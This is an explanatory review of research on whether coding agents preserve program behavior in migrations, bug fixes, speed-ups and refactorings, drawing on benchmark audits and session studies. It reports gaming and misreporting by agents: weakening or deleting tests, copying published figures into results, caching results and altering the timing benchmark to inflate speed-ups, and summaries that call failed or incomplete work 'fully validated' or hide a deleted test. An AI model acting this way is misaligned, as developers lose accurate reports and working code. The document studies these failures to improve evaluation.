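Exact comparison is impossible here because training involves randomness. The published result can also be an unsuitable target. The makemore project reports a loss (a measure of prediction error) of about 1.92, but the researchers' eight runs of its unmodified code averaged 1.989, so the original code would have failed a target of 1.92. The researchers instead accepted any loss up to 2.023, two standard deviations above their own average.

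An agent can reach the target number in the wrong way, so two judges, both using GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed all 102 results that reached it and rejected 56. In one migration, the agent had written the published figure into its results next to its own figure, and in another, the agent had tested its model on the training data. However, 21 of the rejections were for agents that rebuilt the migrated code inside the starting script after the researchers had told them to leave the rest unchanged. Cai and colleagues checked many of the rejections by hand and found them sound, but they don't give an error rate for the judges.

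Of 140 migrations, 44 passed after a final check that the trained model's weights load into the original PyTorch program. Claude Opus 5 passed 15 of 20, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 9. Claude Opus 5 usually ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before submitting its work. Muse Spark 1.3 called one migration "fully validated" although the migration's score was far below the published figure.

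A single number shows little of a repository's behavior. The two largest projects that agents migrated successfully, x-transformers and HSTU, shrank to a fraction of their original size. The prompt was to port the repository "entirely", but the new versions kept the code needed for the main experiment and not every option in the old libraries. That may be enough for a researcher who only wants to repeat the experiment, but not for one who uses a missing option.

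### Keeping the tests away from the translator

If the agent that translates a program also writes the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, an agent that overlooks the possibility of commas in timestamps will neither handle those commas nor test for them. Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *CodeMeepo* that an agent can make its own tests pass as easily by weakening them as by improving the code. They therefore build their migration system around a test suite that exists before the migration starts and the agents may not edit.

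The system divides the work among several agents. One translates the code, and another runs the outside tests and reports which ones failed and the likely cause, without sharing the tests' code. The translator also writes unit tests to find its own mistakes. Code that fails them goes back for repair, but passing them doesn't count as evidence that the migration is correct. A conventional program, not a language model, decides when the work is finished.

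Habibi and colleagues tried this on nine projects, all with Claude Sonnet 5. The finished migrations passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests. ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent system that relies mainly on tests it translates or writes itself, passed 1,129. The comparison somewhat favors Habibi and colleagues' system, which repairs its code using reports from the same tests that later determine its score.

The largest project was a Python program that manages optical modules in network switches. The researchers wrote 105 black-box tests for it, which ran on a simulated switch. After the agents had worked through the stages covering all 105, another agent compared the old and new code part by part. It found that the Rust version lacked four behaviors that no test exercised, including the command-line options and a rule to wait for the port configuration before starting up. The system added each one to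 the plan.

Ye and colleagues separated the roles further in their ports of existing applications to Lean. Once a port was frozen, test-design agents that had not written it looked for boundary cases, untested behavior, and inputs on which competing ports disagreed. Comparing ports is an easy way to find errors, because when two disagree, at least one must differ from the original. These agents produced 33,671 tests for 40 migration targets. The final score came from a separate set of tests that no agent could see or learn from at any point, so agents could not fit their repairs to it.

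In the comparison by Habibi and colleagues, a language model reads the code to find parts that are missing, unfinished or only partly translated. It could easily miss the go-yaml difference, because the Zig version has code for reading timestamps, and that code works on every timestamp without a comma.

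## Bug fixes and speed-ups that pass the tests but change other behavior

A refactoring or a migration should leave all of a program's observable behavior as it was. A bug fix has to change some of it, and developers seldom bother to add that the agent should leave the rest alone. The condition from the first section then becomes

O(N) = O(P) on every permitted input outside B,

where P is the old program, N is the new one, and B is the set of inputs that the bug affects. On inputs in B, the new program has to give the right answer instead of the old one. Nobody writes B down. A bug report typically describes one input in it, and the agent has to infer the others.

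Benchmarks check the two parts of the request with two groups of tests. SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, pairs real bug reports from Python projects with the patches (sets of code edits) that the projects' developers wrote to resolve them. To check the fix, each task has at least one test that fails on the old code and passes after the human patch. An agent's patch must also not break any tests that pass both before and after the human patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 developers.

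### Silencing a check instead of correcting it

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy refuses to create a point in the plane if a coordinate is imaginary. A user reported that it also refused to create the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation of expressions was off. The check looks roughly like this:

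```python
if any(c.is_number and im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

`im(c)` is the imaginary part of c. Normally `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, `im(1)` remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects the point even though nothing in it is imaginary.

SymPy's developers replaced `im(c)` with `im(c).is_zero is False`, which is true only if SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory, a coding agent, instead put the whole check inside `if evaluate:`, so it no longer runs when evaluation is off.

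Both patches create the point (1, 2), and both pass the benchmark's tests. They differ on `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The human patch raises an error, as the old code did, but the agent's patch creates the invalid point. The agent changed the behavior on both inputs, although only (1, 2) belongs to B.

### An audit of 877 passing patches

The SymPy patch is one of 877 that Wang and colleagues audited. The patches came from three systems, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, and all had counted as correct on SWE-bench Verified.

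The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the bug. When the researchers also ran the projects' other test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' own patch passed. One of these patches made the web framework Django encode session data in a way that its own decoding function could not read.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for inputs on which an agent's patch and the human patch behave differently. It finds up to ten functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the edited code. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary between runs. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches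 (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests.

PatchDiff found differences in 56 of 133 patches. Two ordinary test generators, which try to cover as much code as possible, found none in the same patches. The comparison is a little unfair because one generator produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for only 40.

The researchers examined 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand:

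| Verdict | Patches |
| --- | --- |
| Incorrect: broke behavior unrelated to the bug | 11 |
| Incorrect: fixed the bug for only some inputs | 6 |
| Incorrect: added an unnecessary change in behavior | 3 |
| Incorrect: contained a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

The SymPy patch is in the first row. The first and third rows together contain 14 patches that certainly changed something they should have left alone. If the sample is typical, about 47 of the 260 divergent patches did so. Another 23 patches failed the developers' wider tests without showing a difference in PatchDiff. That makes about 70 of 877 patches, or 8%, close to the 7.2% estimated for small Python refactorings. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 6% to 11%.

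Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were incorrect for any reason, which would inflate the systems' reported success rates by about 6 percentage points. This estimate counts every uncertain patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, about 31% of the passing patches would be incorrect.

### Why a difference from the human patch is not yet an error

In 36 of the 77 patches (46.8%), the agent made the same change as the developers but implemented it differently. Another 21 (27.3%) changed more behavior than the developers' patch did. Of these, 13 handled extra situations, for example by adding a safety check, and 8 altered the program's logic. Four patches changed less behavior than the developers' patch, and the other 16 had no change in common with it.

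An extra change is a reason to check a patch more closely, since faulty ones account for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. But an added safety check can also improve the code, and it may even be needed to fix the reported bug if the developers overlooked an input in B.

Human patches can also have bugs. In another SymPy task, the program converted one-element tuples to text as `(1)` instead of `(1,)`, omitting the comma that Python requires. The developers' patch always adds a comma before the closing parenthesis, so it converts an empty tuple to `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. LearnByInteract's patch leaves the comma out when the tuple is empty. A benchmark that counted every difference from the developers' patch as an error would penalize the agent for avoiding this bug.

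For some differences, the written requirements don't specify which behavior is correct. A bug in the plotting library Matplotlib prevented users from saving certain figures to a file. CodeStory's patch drops the figure's canvas, the object the figure is drawn on, when saving, and loads the figure without one. The developers' patch keeps the canvas accessible after loading. The bug report doesn't mention the canvas, so the researchers included CodeStory's patch among the 51 cases they classed as uncertain.

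### Later audits and the fate of the benchmark

In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (November 2026), Wu, Feng and colleagues review this audit alongside 32 other studies. They re-read the published evidence but did not rerun any patches. They accept the counts of 68, 260 and 22, and note that the estimate for all 877 patches holds only if the sample of 77 was representative.

They also discuss an older study of Java patches that supports caution about both researchers' correctness labels and differences found by generated tests. Among 257 patches that earlier researchers had labeled correct, generated tests revealed 16 differences from the reference code. Ten were real errors that the earlier researchers had missed, and six were false alarms.

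Some recorded passes were wrong because of defects in the program that SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log. According to Wu and colleagues, an audit called UTBoost fixed this program, which changed the outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on SWE-bench Lite, another subset that overlaps with Verified. This fix was separate from the new tests that UTBoost added.

*SWE-ABS*, another study they review, strengthened the tests and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. The new tests rely partly on the human patches, so this figure is not a measured error rate. Before the main experiment, *SWE-ABS* had revised or removed tests tied to incidental details of the human patch in 53 of the 500 tasks.

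OpenAI looked for the opposite mistake, tests that reject correct patches. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which models had performed inconsistently. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose ones that models struggled with. The audit of the 877 patches doesn't depend on the benchmark being a good measure of ability, but it covers systems from before 2026, so its 8% rate may not hold for current agents.

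### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Outside a benchmark, an agent that fixes a bug often has to write the test for it too, so, as in a migration, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed model-written tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After another round of repair guided by the model-written tests, 251 patches passed those tests, but 64 of them (25.5%) failed the hidden ones. Patches that failed the hidden tests made up 14 of the net increase of 22.

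Newer models write tests that catch most incorrect patches but reject many correct ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents' tests against 82,579 patches for 619 bugs, counting a patch as correct if the original benchmark did. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected an average of 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% and accepted 66.8%.

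In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if its default setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test reproduced the failure but didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the bug report nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The bug report doesn't specify whether order matters, so the official tests may themselves be too strict.

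GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly in only 9.2% of tasks, the best result of the 12 configurations. This standard is strict because each task has about 133 patches on average, and one misclassified patch fails the task. The 50.2% figure is more worrying for agents that use their own tests, because an agent that relies on a mistaken test may rewrite a correct patch until it passes.

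### Making code faster

When someone asks for faster code, the running time should fall and every result should stay the same. As far as tests can show, most attempts do keep the results the same. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents' code passed the correctness check in 3,837 of 4,068 speed-up steps (94.3%). When a step didn't earn full credit, it was usually because the code was correct but not fast enough.

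That gives an agent an incentive to make the code look faster. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a report on reward hacking in 2025. One task in the report was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model without changing the script's behavior.

In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected 102 speed-up tasks from the histories of ten codebases. An agent succeeds if its code passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. In a later audit, Shetty and Jain (2025) gave GPT-5 each agent's patch, the expert's patch, the tests and a list of criteria. They asked it several times whether the agent's patch was a genuine improvement and used the majority verdict.

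On average, 18% of the attempts passed the correctness tests but were shortcuts according to GPT-5. For OpenAI's o3, the figure was 30%. Some patches stored earlier results, some fitted the code to the kind of input the tests used, and others deleted features. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of flagged patches by hand to tune the detector, which helps remove false alarms but can't reveal shortcuts that the detector missed. Many of the shortcuts also did not meet the 95% requirement, so they inflated the benchmark's final scores by less than 18 percentage points.

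### How the timing affects the shortcuts

The most common shortcut in a 2026 experiment was to store results between runs. Suppose the agent makes `unique` save its answer for a list and return it the next time it receives that list. If a benchmark calls the function 1,000 times on the same list and averages the times, the function does the slow work once and looks almost 1,000 times faster. A user who calls it only once gains nothing, and a user who adds an element to the list between calls may get an outdated answer.

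In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 speed-up tasks to an agent using GPT-5.1 and told it the running time after each attempt. The agent matched the human expert on 62 tasks, but a detector flagged 18 of those patches as shortcuts, leaving 44. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or kept some other state between runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment but timed only the first run, the agent matched the expert on 49 tasks and the detector flagged 3, leaving 46. The number of genuine successes hardly changed, so the original timing method had mostly added false ones.

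The measured rate of shortcuts therefore depends on the measurement method as well as the model. Storing a result is often a legitimate optimization if the developer's program repeats the same calculation, but not if only the benchmark does.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *PERFOPT-Bench* when they examined unusually large speedups by agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models. In one case, the agent studied how the benchmark's validator ran the program, then fitted the source code to those conditions. Developers also tune code for typical workloads, so the researchers had to judge each case individually. They counted a speedup only if it should persist when the data was replaced with equivalent data. They found shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, but describe this as an observation from a limited audit, not a measured rate.

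There is a safe way to specialize. If g is a fast version that is correct only on inputs with some property, such as sorted lists, Ye and colleagues define the replacement as

h(x) = g(x) if x has the property, and the original f(x) otherwise.

The replacement h gives the same result as f on every input, but it has to check the property on each call. An agent that submits g alone has changed the program's behavior, unless the callers guarantee the property.

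### Fast code for graphics processors

Many speed-up studies use GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors and replace slower code in machine learning. Benchmarks usually check a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied stricter checks to kernels that had already passed such tests, and 62.1% failed.

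How much of this matters depends on which inputs are permitted. All 213 accepted kernels in a second collection failed the full set of checks, mostly because they supported only one number format by design. Without the number-format checks, 43 kernels (20.2%) failed. Of those, 37 worked only for the input dimensions they were written for, which is harmless in a program that never uses any others.

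A wrong kernel can also pass because of the choice of test inputs. If every number in the test data is positive, a kernel that should replace negative numbers with zero can pass by returning its input unchanged. The benchmark *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests, including some with the signs reversed, and these caught most failures of this kind. Of the 453 kernels that still ran faster than the original under the stricter rules, two language models both flagged 6, and a manual review confirmed 4 as shortcuts. That is under 1%, but the count leaves out any shortcut that only one of the models flagged.

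### Accidents and shortcuts the agent recognized

A kernel that fails on other input sizes may contain a shortcut or an ordinary mistake. To show that mistakes can also pass tests, *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) planted the kinds of errors that language models make, such as a missing square root or a wrong constant, in nine kernels. Tests with varied inputs caught all nine. The result measures the tests, but because the errors were planted, it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

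Feedback from tests can reduce ordinary mistakes. On the GSO tasks, Deng and colleagues found that 91.2% of the patches passed the hidden correctness tests when the agent received only running times, and 96.1% when it also received the results of the project's affected tests. But this feedback wouldn't discourage an agent from storing results between runs, because the stored results pass the tests.

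Researchers often can't tell from the code alone which of the two happened. CodeStory may have skipped SymPy's check because it misread the cause of the bug, or because skipping it was the quickest way to remove the error message. The agent's written reasoning, when available, is better evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes the reasoning of an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication script four times faster. After reading how the benchmark measured speed, the agent wrote that it could improve the reported ratio without making the code much faster, and that this was "simpler and more reliable" than rewriting the algorithm. It altered the benchmark and made a superficial change to the script. The reported speedup was 5.1 times, almost all of it due to the altered benchmark.

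This single example was chosen to illustrate a category, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. The 18% from Shetty and Jain doesn't show that either, because GPT-5 judged the patches without seeing the agents' reasoning. The 18% may include patches by agents that thought using a stored result was a legitimate optimization.

A proof of equivalence, which Ye and colleagues required for every rewrite, rules out a wrong result whether the agent made a mistake or took a shortcut. It would not have exposed the altered benchmark, because it covers a function's results, not its speed. To prevent that kind of change, the developer has to keep the timing code where the agent can't edit it.

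## Whether agents notice a behavior change in finished work

After an agent finishes an edit and every test passes, a developer can give a model the old and new code and ask whether the edit lost any behavior. Several models do this well on programs of a few lines. In one company's experiment on longer code, agents always restored a missing check when the code had only been moved to new files, but rarely when it had been rewritten.

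### Short programs with known bugs

Before testing any model, Gheyi and colleagues defined behavior change from the viewpoint of client code, which uses a program only through its public methods. By their definition, a refactoring preserves behavior if the new program compiles and the same client code gets the same return values, printed output, exceptions and visible changes of state from both versions. The comparison leaves out running time and any method that exists in only one version, so deleting a public method does not in itself count as a change, although it would break outside code that calls it.

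One of the 41 behavior changes in their collection comes from the programming tool Eclipse. A class A has a method `k` that returns 10, and its subclass B has its own `k` that returns 20. B also has a method `m`, which calls `super.k()`, A's version, so it returns 10. Eclipse moved `m` into C, a subclass of B. In C, `super` refers to B, so `m` returns 20. The new program compiles, and the text of `m` is unchanged.

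The researchers gave each model both programs and a choice of three answers: behavior preserved, compilation error, or behavior change. A model that answered "behavior change" also had to write a unit test. That answer counted as correct only if the test compiled against both versions and gave different outcomes. For the Eclipse bug, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that expects `new C().m()` to return 10.

| Model | Behavior changes detected, out of 41 | False alarms on 50 correct refactorings |
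| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40 | not measured |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 | not measured |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | not measured |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 37 | not measured |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | not measured |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | not measured |

With only 41 cases, a score of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate from 81% to 97%, so the first six models can't be ranked. The task was also easier than checking real work. The original programs averaged 11 lines, and the bug reports are public, some of them since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers tested two models again after adding comments, unused variables and other inert code to the original programs, and the results hardly changed. But they point out that a model that had memorized a bug might still recognize it after such changes.

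Detection also depended on temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. With temperature set to zero, GPT-5.4 detected 24 of the 41 changes, down from 38, and classified 15 of the other 17 as preserving behavior. That was a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The false alarms come from 50 small refactorings in which SafeRefactor, a tool that generates tests, had found no difference in behavior, so the label "correct" also depends on tests. GPT-5.4 was allowed more reasoning effort here than in the main experiment, which probably helped it.

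Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false warnings when most refactorings are correct. Suppose 7% of the refactorings that pass their tests changed behavior, as in the earlier estimate for small Python programs, so that 70 out of 1,000 are faulty. A checker with GPT-5.4's rates would flag about 65 of those and 37 of the 930 correct ones, so 64% of its warnings would be right. With GPT-OSS-20B's rates, it would flag 130 correct ones, and only a third of its warnings would be right. If these rates held for ordinary code, either checker would be a large improvement, because about 5 faulty refactorings would go unflagged, compared with 70 without a checker.

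Gheyi and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 on 44 refactorings in five open-source Java projects. These projects were too large to fit in a prompt, so the prompt included only the diff, which shows the changed lines and a little context. For 18 of the 44, the model's answer was inconclusive, mainly because the diff didn't show the callers and subclasses that might depend on the old code. It classified 24 as preserving behavior and 2 as changing it. The researchers could not confirm the 2 reported changes and had no independent test of the 24.

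A coding agent can read the rest of the repository as well as the diff, but it still has to work out what to look for.

### A check missing from a finished refactoring

Rank One Labs studied whether agents notice a behavior change in finished work, using its production codebase, Oakridge. It published the results as *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a study from assay, its framework for experiments on agents. The study followed a mistake in real work. According to the completion report on a large refactoring, Oakridge's operator app had moved entirely to a new internal interface, but some code still used the old one.

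In the experiment, agents received a finished refactoring of real Oakridge code from which the researchers had removed one behavioral check. The agents also received the log of the session in which the code had supposedly been written and approved. A hidden test failed until an agent put the check back.

| What the agents had to verify | Sessions that restored the check |
| --- | --- |
| Code moved to new modules | 36 of 36 |
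| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| A move that also reshaped the code | 0 of 11 |
| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |

The difference between the first row and the two long rewrites is far too large to be chance variation between sessions. The same three models produced the 36 successes on moved code and the 2 in 17 on the shorter rewrite, so the choice of model doesn't explain it either. But each long rewrite is a single piece of code. More sessions on it would improve the estimate for that piece but give little evidence of how agents would do on another company's rewrite. The study is also one company's work on its own codebase.

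The refactoring in the fourth row had really shipped with the omission, but the experiment allowed edits only in certain files, which ruled out a correct repair. The zero therefore doesn't show that the agents failed to notice the omission. Their verdicts are more informative, because an agent that couldn't fix the omission could still have reported it. In 10 of the 11 sessions, the agent called the work complete.

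The last row combines two kinds of omission. In 51 of the 74 sessions, the missing check was part of the old behavior, and agents restored it in 8 (about 16%). In the other 23, the check was part of a new fix, and no agent restored it. Carefully comparing the work with the old code might not have helped in those 23 sessions, because the old code may have nothing that corresponds to a new fix.

The researchers' sessions didn't show whether agents check a teammate's work but trust their own earlier sign-off, which was the original question. The results also don't show how often agents wrongly sign off ordinary work, where nobody has planted an omission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

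### How a rewrite hides a missing check

Assay suggests that agents may do better when each old check has a visible counterpart in the new code, but adds that the sessions do not isolate this factor. A small example makes the explanation plausible. Suppose the old code for withdrawing money is

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount")
    if account.frozen:
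        raise PermissionError("frozen")
    if amount > account.balance:
        raise ValueError("funds")
    account.balance -= amount
```

If an agent moves a function to another file and drops the check for frozen accounts, anyone who compares the two versions side by side can see that the two lines containing the check are missing and every other line is unchanged.

Now suppose the agent rewrites the function instead:

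```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    payment = Payment(amount)
    account.ledger.post(-payment.value)
```

`Payment` rejects amounts of zero or less, and the ledger prevents negative balances, with the same errors as before. Again only the check for frozen accounts is missing. But this time none of the three old `if` statements has a counterpart in the new function, so an unmatched line no longer indicates a lost check. The reader has to look for each check elsewhere, and finds two of them in `Payment` and the ledger. To conclude that the third is gone, the reader has to search everything the call passes through, including the callers. Each line of the new function looks reasonable by itself, and an agent that reads only the new code has no reason to think about frozen accounts.

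A rewrite can also keep the correspondence visible if it contains a list such as `[positive_amount, enough_funds]`, because a reader can match the old checks to the rules one by one. The 11 successes in 11 sessions fit this explanation, because that code was a rewrite too. Those sessions used only two models, though, and the code may have been easier for other reasons. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents two versions of one refactoring, written in both styles at the same length and missing the same check.

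Behavior can also change when all the lines match. In the Eclipse example, every line of `m` is identical after the move, but the method returns a different number. Side-by-side reading is good for finding deleted lines, but it often misses a line whose meaning depends on its location.

Running the code avoids both problems, though someone has to write the tests. If a developer calls the old and new `withdraw` on a frozen account, the old version raises an error and the new one takes the money, however the agent arranged the new code. Each `if` in the old code describes a case worth trying, so an agent could write a test that triggers each check and run the tests on both versions. In the Oakridge sessions, a single hidden test was enough to expose the omission.

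### Verdicts and tests that run

*EquiBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent, using 2,400 pairs of programs. *EquiBench* argues that the task requires a deep understanding of what programs do, because the model has to reason about all possible inputs. Some pairs are equivalent and others are not, so a model that always gives the same answer gets every pair of the other kind wrong. In contrast, all 41 behavior-changing refactorings in Gheyi and colleagues' collection are faulty, so a model that always answered "behavior change" would have given the right verdict on every one of them.

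A developer checking a new refactoring has no answer key, and a model's explanation can be convincing but wrong. In one of Gheyi and colleagues' cases, a refactoring by the programming tool NetBeans produced the expression `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`. GPT-5.4 accepted it in all five runs and argued that the call was valid. GPT-OSS-20B, which was much worse at recognizing compilation errors overall, correctly rejected it in all five, because the part in parentheses is a plain integer, which has no methods in Java. A developer who did not know that rule could not tell from the explanations which model was right, but could find out by compiling the code.

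A developer can check a reported behavior change if it comes with a test, by running the test on both versions of the code and seeing whether the outcomes differ. The six verifiers in *SWE Refactor Bench* had to supply such a test, and the tool by Ayub and colleagues also does so. For one commit that renamed a private method for copying arrays, a model wrote code that stores an array, changes the original, and reads back the stored one. If the renamed method no longer made a copy, the change would appear in the stored array.

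This standard counts some correct verdicts as failures. Over five runs on the 41 behavior changes, or 205 answers per model, GPT-OSS-20B failed 23 times. In 15 of those it had answered "behavior change" but wrote a test that didn't compile or didn't reveal the difference. GPT-5.4 failed 20 times, only 6 of them in this way. Counting verdicts alone would raise GPT-OSS-20B's score from 88.8% to 96.1%, above GPT-5.4's 93.2% by the same count. The additional answers may not deserve credit, because a model can say that behavior changed and be wrong about how.

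Asking a model for a running test makes it safe to try again, because the developer can keep the tests that work and ignore the failed attempts. GPT-OSS-20B had demonstrated all 41 changes at least once by its third run. Repeated verdicts are harder to combine. If a model raises a false alarm on 14% of correct refactorings and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three runs is about 36%, and the developer can't tell it from a real warning by the verdicts alone.

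A test that runs proves that the two versions differ, but not that the difference matters. Both of GPT-5.4's false alarms came with a test that used reflection, a Java feature that lets a program inspect its own parts while running, to access a field. The differences were real, but client code, as Gheyi and colleagues define it, would never observe them. A developer can reject such a test only after deciding what belongs to the observable interface.

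No single test can confirm an agent's report that behavior was preserved, because the report is a claim about every permitted input. The same is true of a report that the work is "complete". An agent can, however, list the checks from the old code that it looked for and the test it ran for each. A developer can then rerun those tests and compare the list with the old code to see which checks the agent never tried.

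## Pull requests and incidents from real projects

Coding agents that work on open-source projects usually submit their changes as pull requests, which maintainers can merge or reject. Several research groups have used the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, to count what agents edit in real projects. They examined the text of the changes without running the old and new programs, so their counts show where behavior could have changed but seldom show whether it did.

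### Refactoring that the commit message leaves out

Horikawa and colleagues took their 14,998 Java commits from AIDev. RefactoringMiner, which compares the structure of code before and after a commit, found at least one refactoring in 5,789 of them. In 3,907 of these, the commit message matched a list of refactoring keywords. The other 1,882 commits had messages that matched no keyword, but they contained 18,801 of the 51,412 refactorings (36.6%). They averaged about ten refactorings each, compared with about eight in the commits whose messages matched.

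The researchers suggest that an agent often refactors nearby code while it adds a feature or fixes a bug. If a bug fix also renames variables and splits up functions, the reviewer has to work out which edits were meant to change behavior, and the message mentions only the fix.

The true share of mixed commits may be higher than 36.6%. The keyword list includes general words such as "fix", "add" and "change", so a commit called "Fix login timeout" counts as announced refactoring if it also renames a variable. The researchers had a language model classify the 3,907 announced commits by purpose, and it labeled 446 as bug fixes. The figure also depends on the method. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) quotes a share of over 53% from an earlier version of the same study.

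*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 85 of 213 pull requests by agents (39.9%) had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of those by humans. Combining purposes is sometimes useful, since a pull request that changes code and adds tests for it counts as having two.

Maintainers merged 86.9% of the pull requests that Horikawa and colleagues studied, but a merge is weak evidence that behavior stayed the same. In a small project, the person who merges may be the one who started the agent, and a reviewer can miss a difference that no test reveals.

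### Twenty-two very large commits

The studies differ on which refactorings agents make most often. Horikawa and colleagues found that the most common were renaming variables (7.6%) and changing their types (6.8%). Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues (2026), in *How do Agents Refactor*, also used AIDev and RefactoringMiner, but found that changes to annotations dominated. An annotation is a label in Java code, such as `@Override`, that a compiler or another program can read. One such change, adding an annotation to a method, made up 22.5% of the refactorings in their sample of 86 projects.

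Most of this disagreement comes from 22 commits by Claude Code, which contained 16,780 of the sample's 36,196 refactorings. Over 91% of those 16,780 were annotation changes. Based on the percentages Ottenhof and colleagues report, these commits account for about 92% of all instances of the sample's three most common operations. Of Horikawa and colleagues' commits, 89.3% came from OpenAI Codex and fewer than 1% from Claude Code.

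The share of all refactorings is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary commit. The median refactoring commit contained 475 refactorings for Claude Code, compared with 2 for Codex, 4 for GitHub Copilot and 3 for human developers.

An annotation change that looks harmless can alter behavior. `@Override` only makes the compiler check that a method replaces an inherited one. But in the web framework Spring, `@Transactional` makes a method's database changes succeed or fail together, so adding or removing it can change what the database contains after an error. Changing a variable's type can also alter behavior. If an agent replaces Java's `long` with `int`, every result stays the same until a value passes about 2.1 billion. RefactoringMiner recognizes such edits by their form but doesn't check whether they preserve behavior.

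Horikawa and colleagues counted signs of poor design before and after each announced refactoring, and the median change was zero. These counts don't measure readability, which better names may still improve. But if the gain is that small, even a low risk of changed behavior may outweigh it.

### Breaking changes by type of task

Ferdous and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior by looking for edits that could break code elsewhere. They compared agents' and humans' pull requests to Python projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Their tool reconstructed the code before and after each edit and searched for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed parameter, each of which they call a potential breaking change. The table gives the share of changed files, counted separately for each commit, in which the tool found at least one potential breaking change.

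| Type of task | Agents | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents had the lower rate overall but the higher rate for refactoring, chores and performance work, where developers most often expect existing behavior to stay the same. Ferdous and colleagues conclude that maintainers should review agents' maintenance work more strictly.

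The comparison between agents and humans is more informative than the comparison between tasks. Refactoring often renames and moves code, so it will match these patterns more often than a bug fix, even when the programmer makes no mistakes. That doesn't explain why agents matched them more often than humans when both were refactoring. The agents may have made riskier edits, or they may have received different refactoring tasks. The files also aren't independent, since one pull request that renames a widely used class can produce many matches.

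A match with one of these patterns also doesn't reliably indicate a change in behavior. The tool would report the harmless renaming of `unique` from the first section, but not the replacement of its loop with `list(set(items))`.

Two of the researchers checked the same 94 reported matches by hand. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, so the matches the tool reports are usually correct. They checked only reported matches, so the results don't show how many the tool missed. The patterns don't cover changes inside a function whose name, parameters and return type stay the same.

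### "Integration Tests Converted"

A record of a coding agent's session contains evidence missing from the finished code, including the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and its report to the developer. Zhang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce examined records of 8,600 sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

In one session, a developer asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The task included removing a feature called auto-commit. One test in `resume_test.go` kept failing, so the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the deletion and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". In its summary for the developer, the agent listed 16 converted tests in that file under the heading "Integration Tests Converted", with a green check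 mark, but did not mention the deletion.

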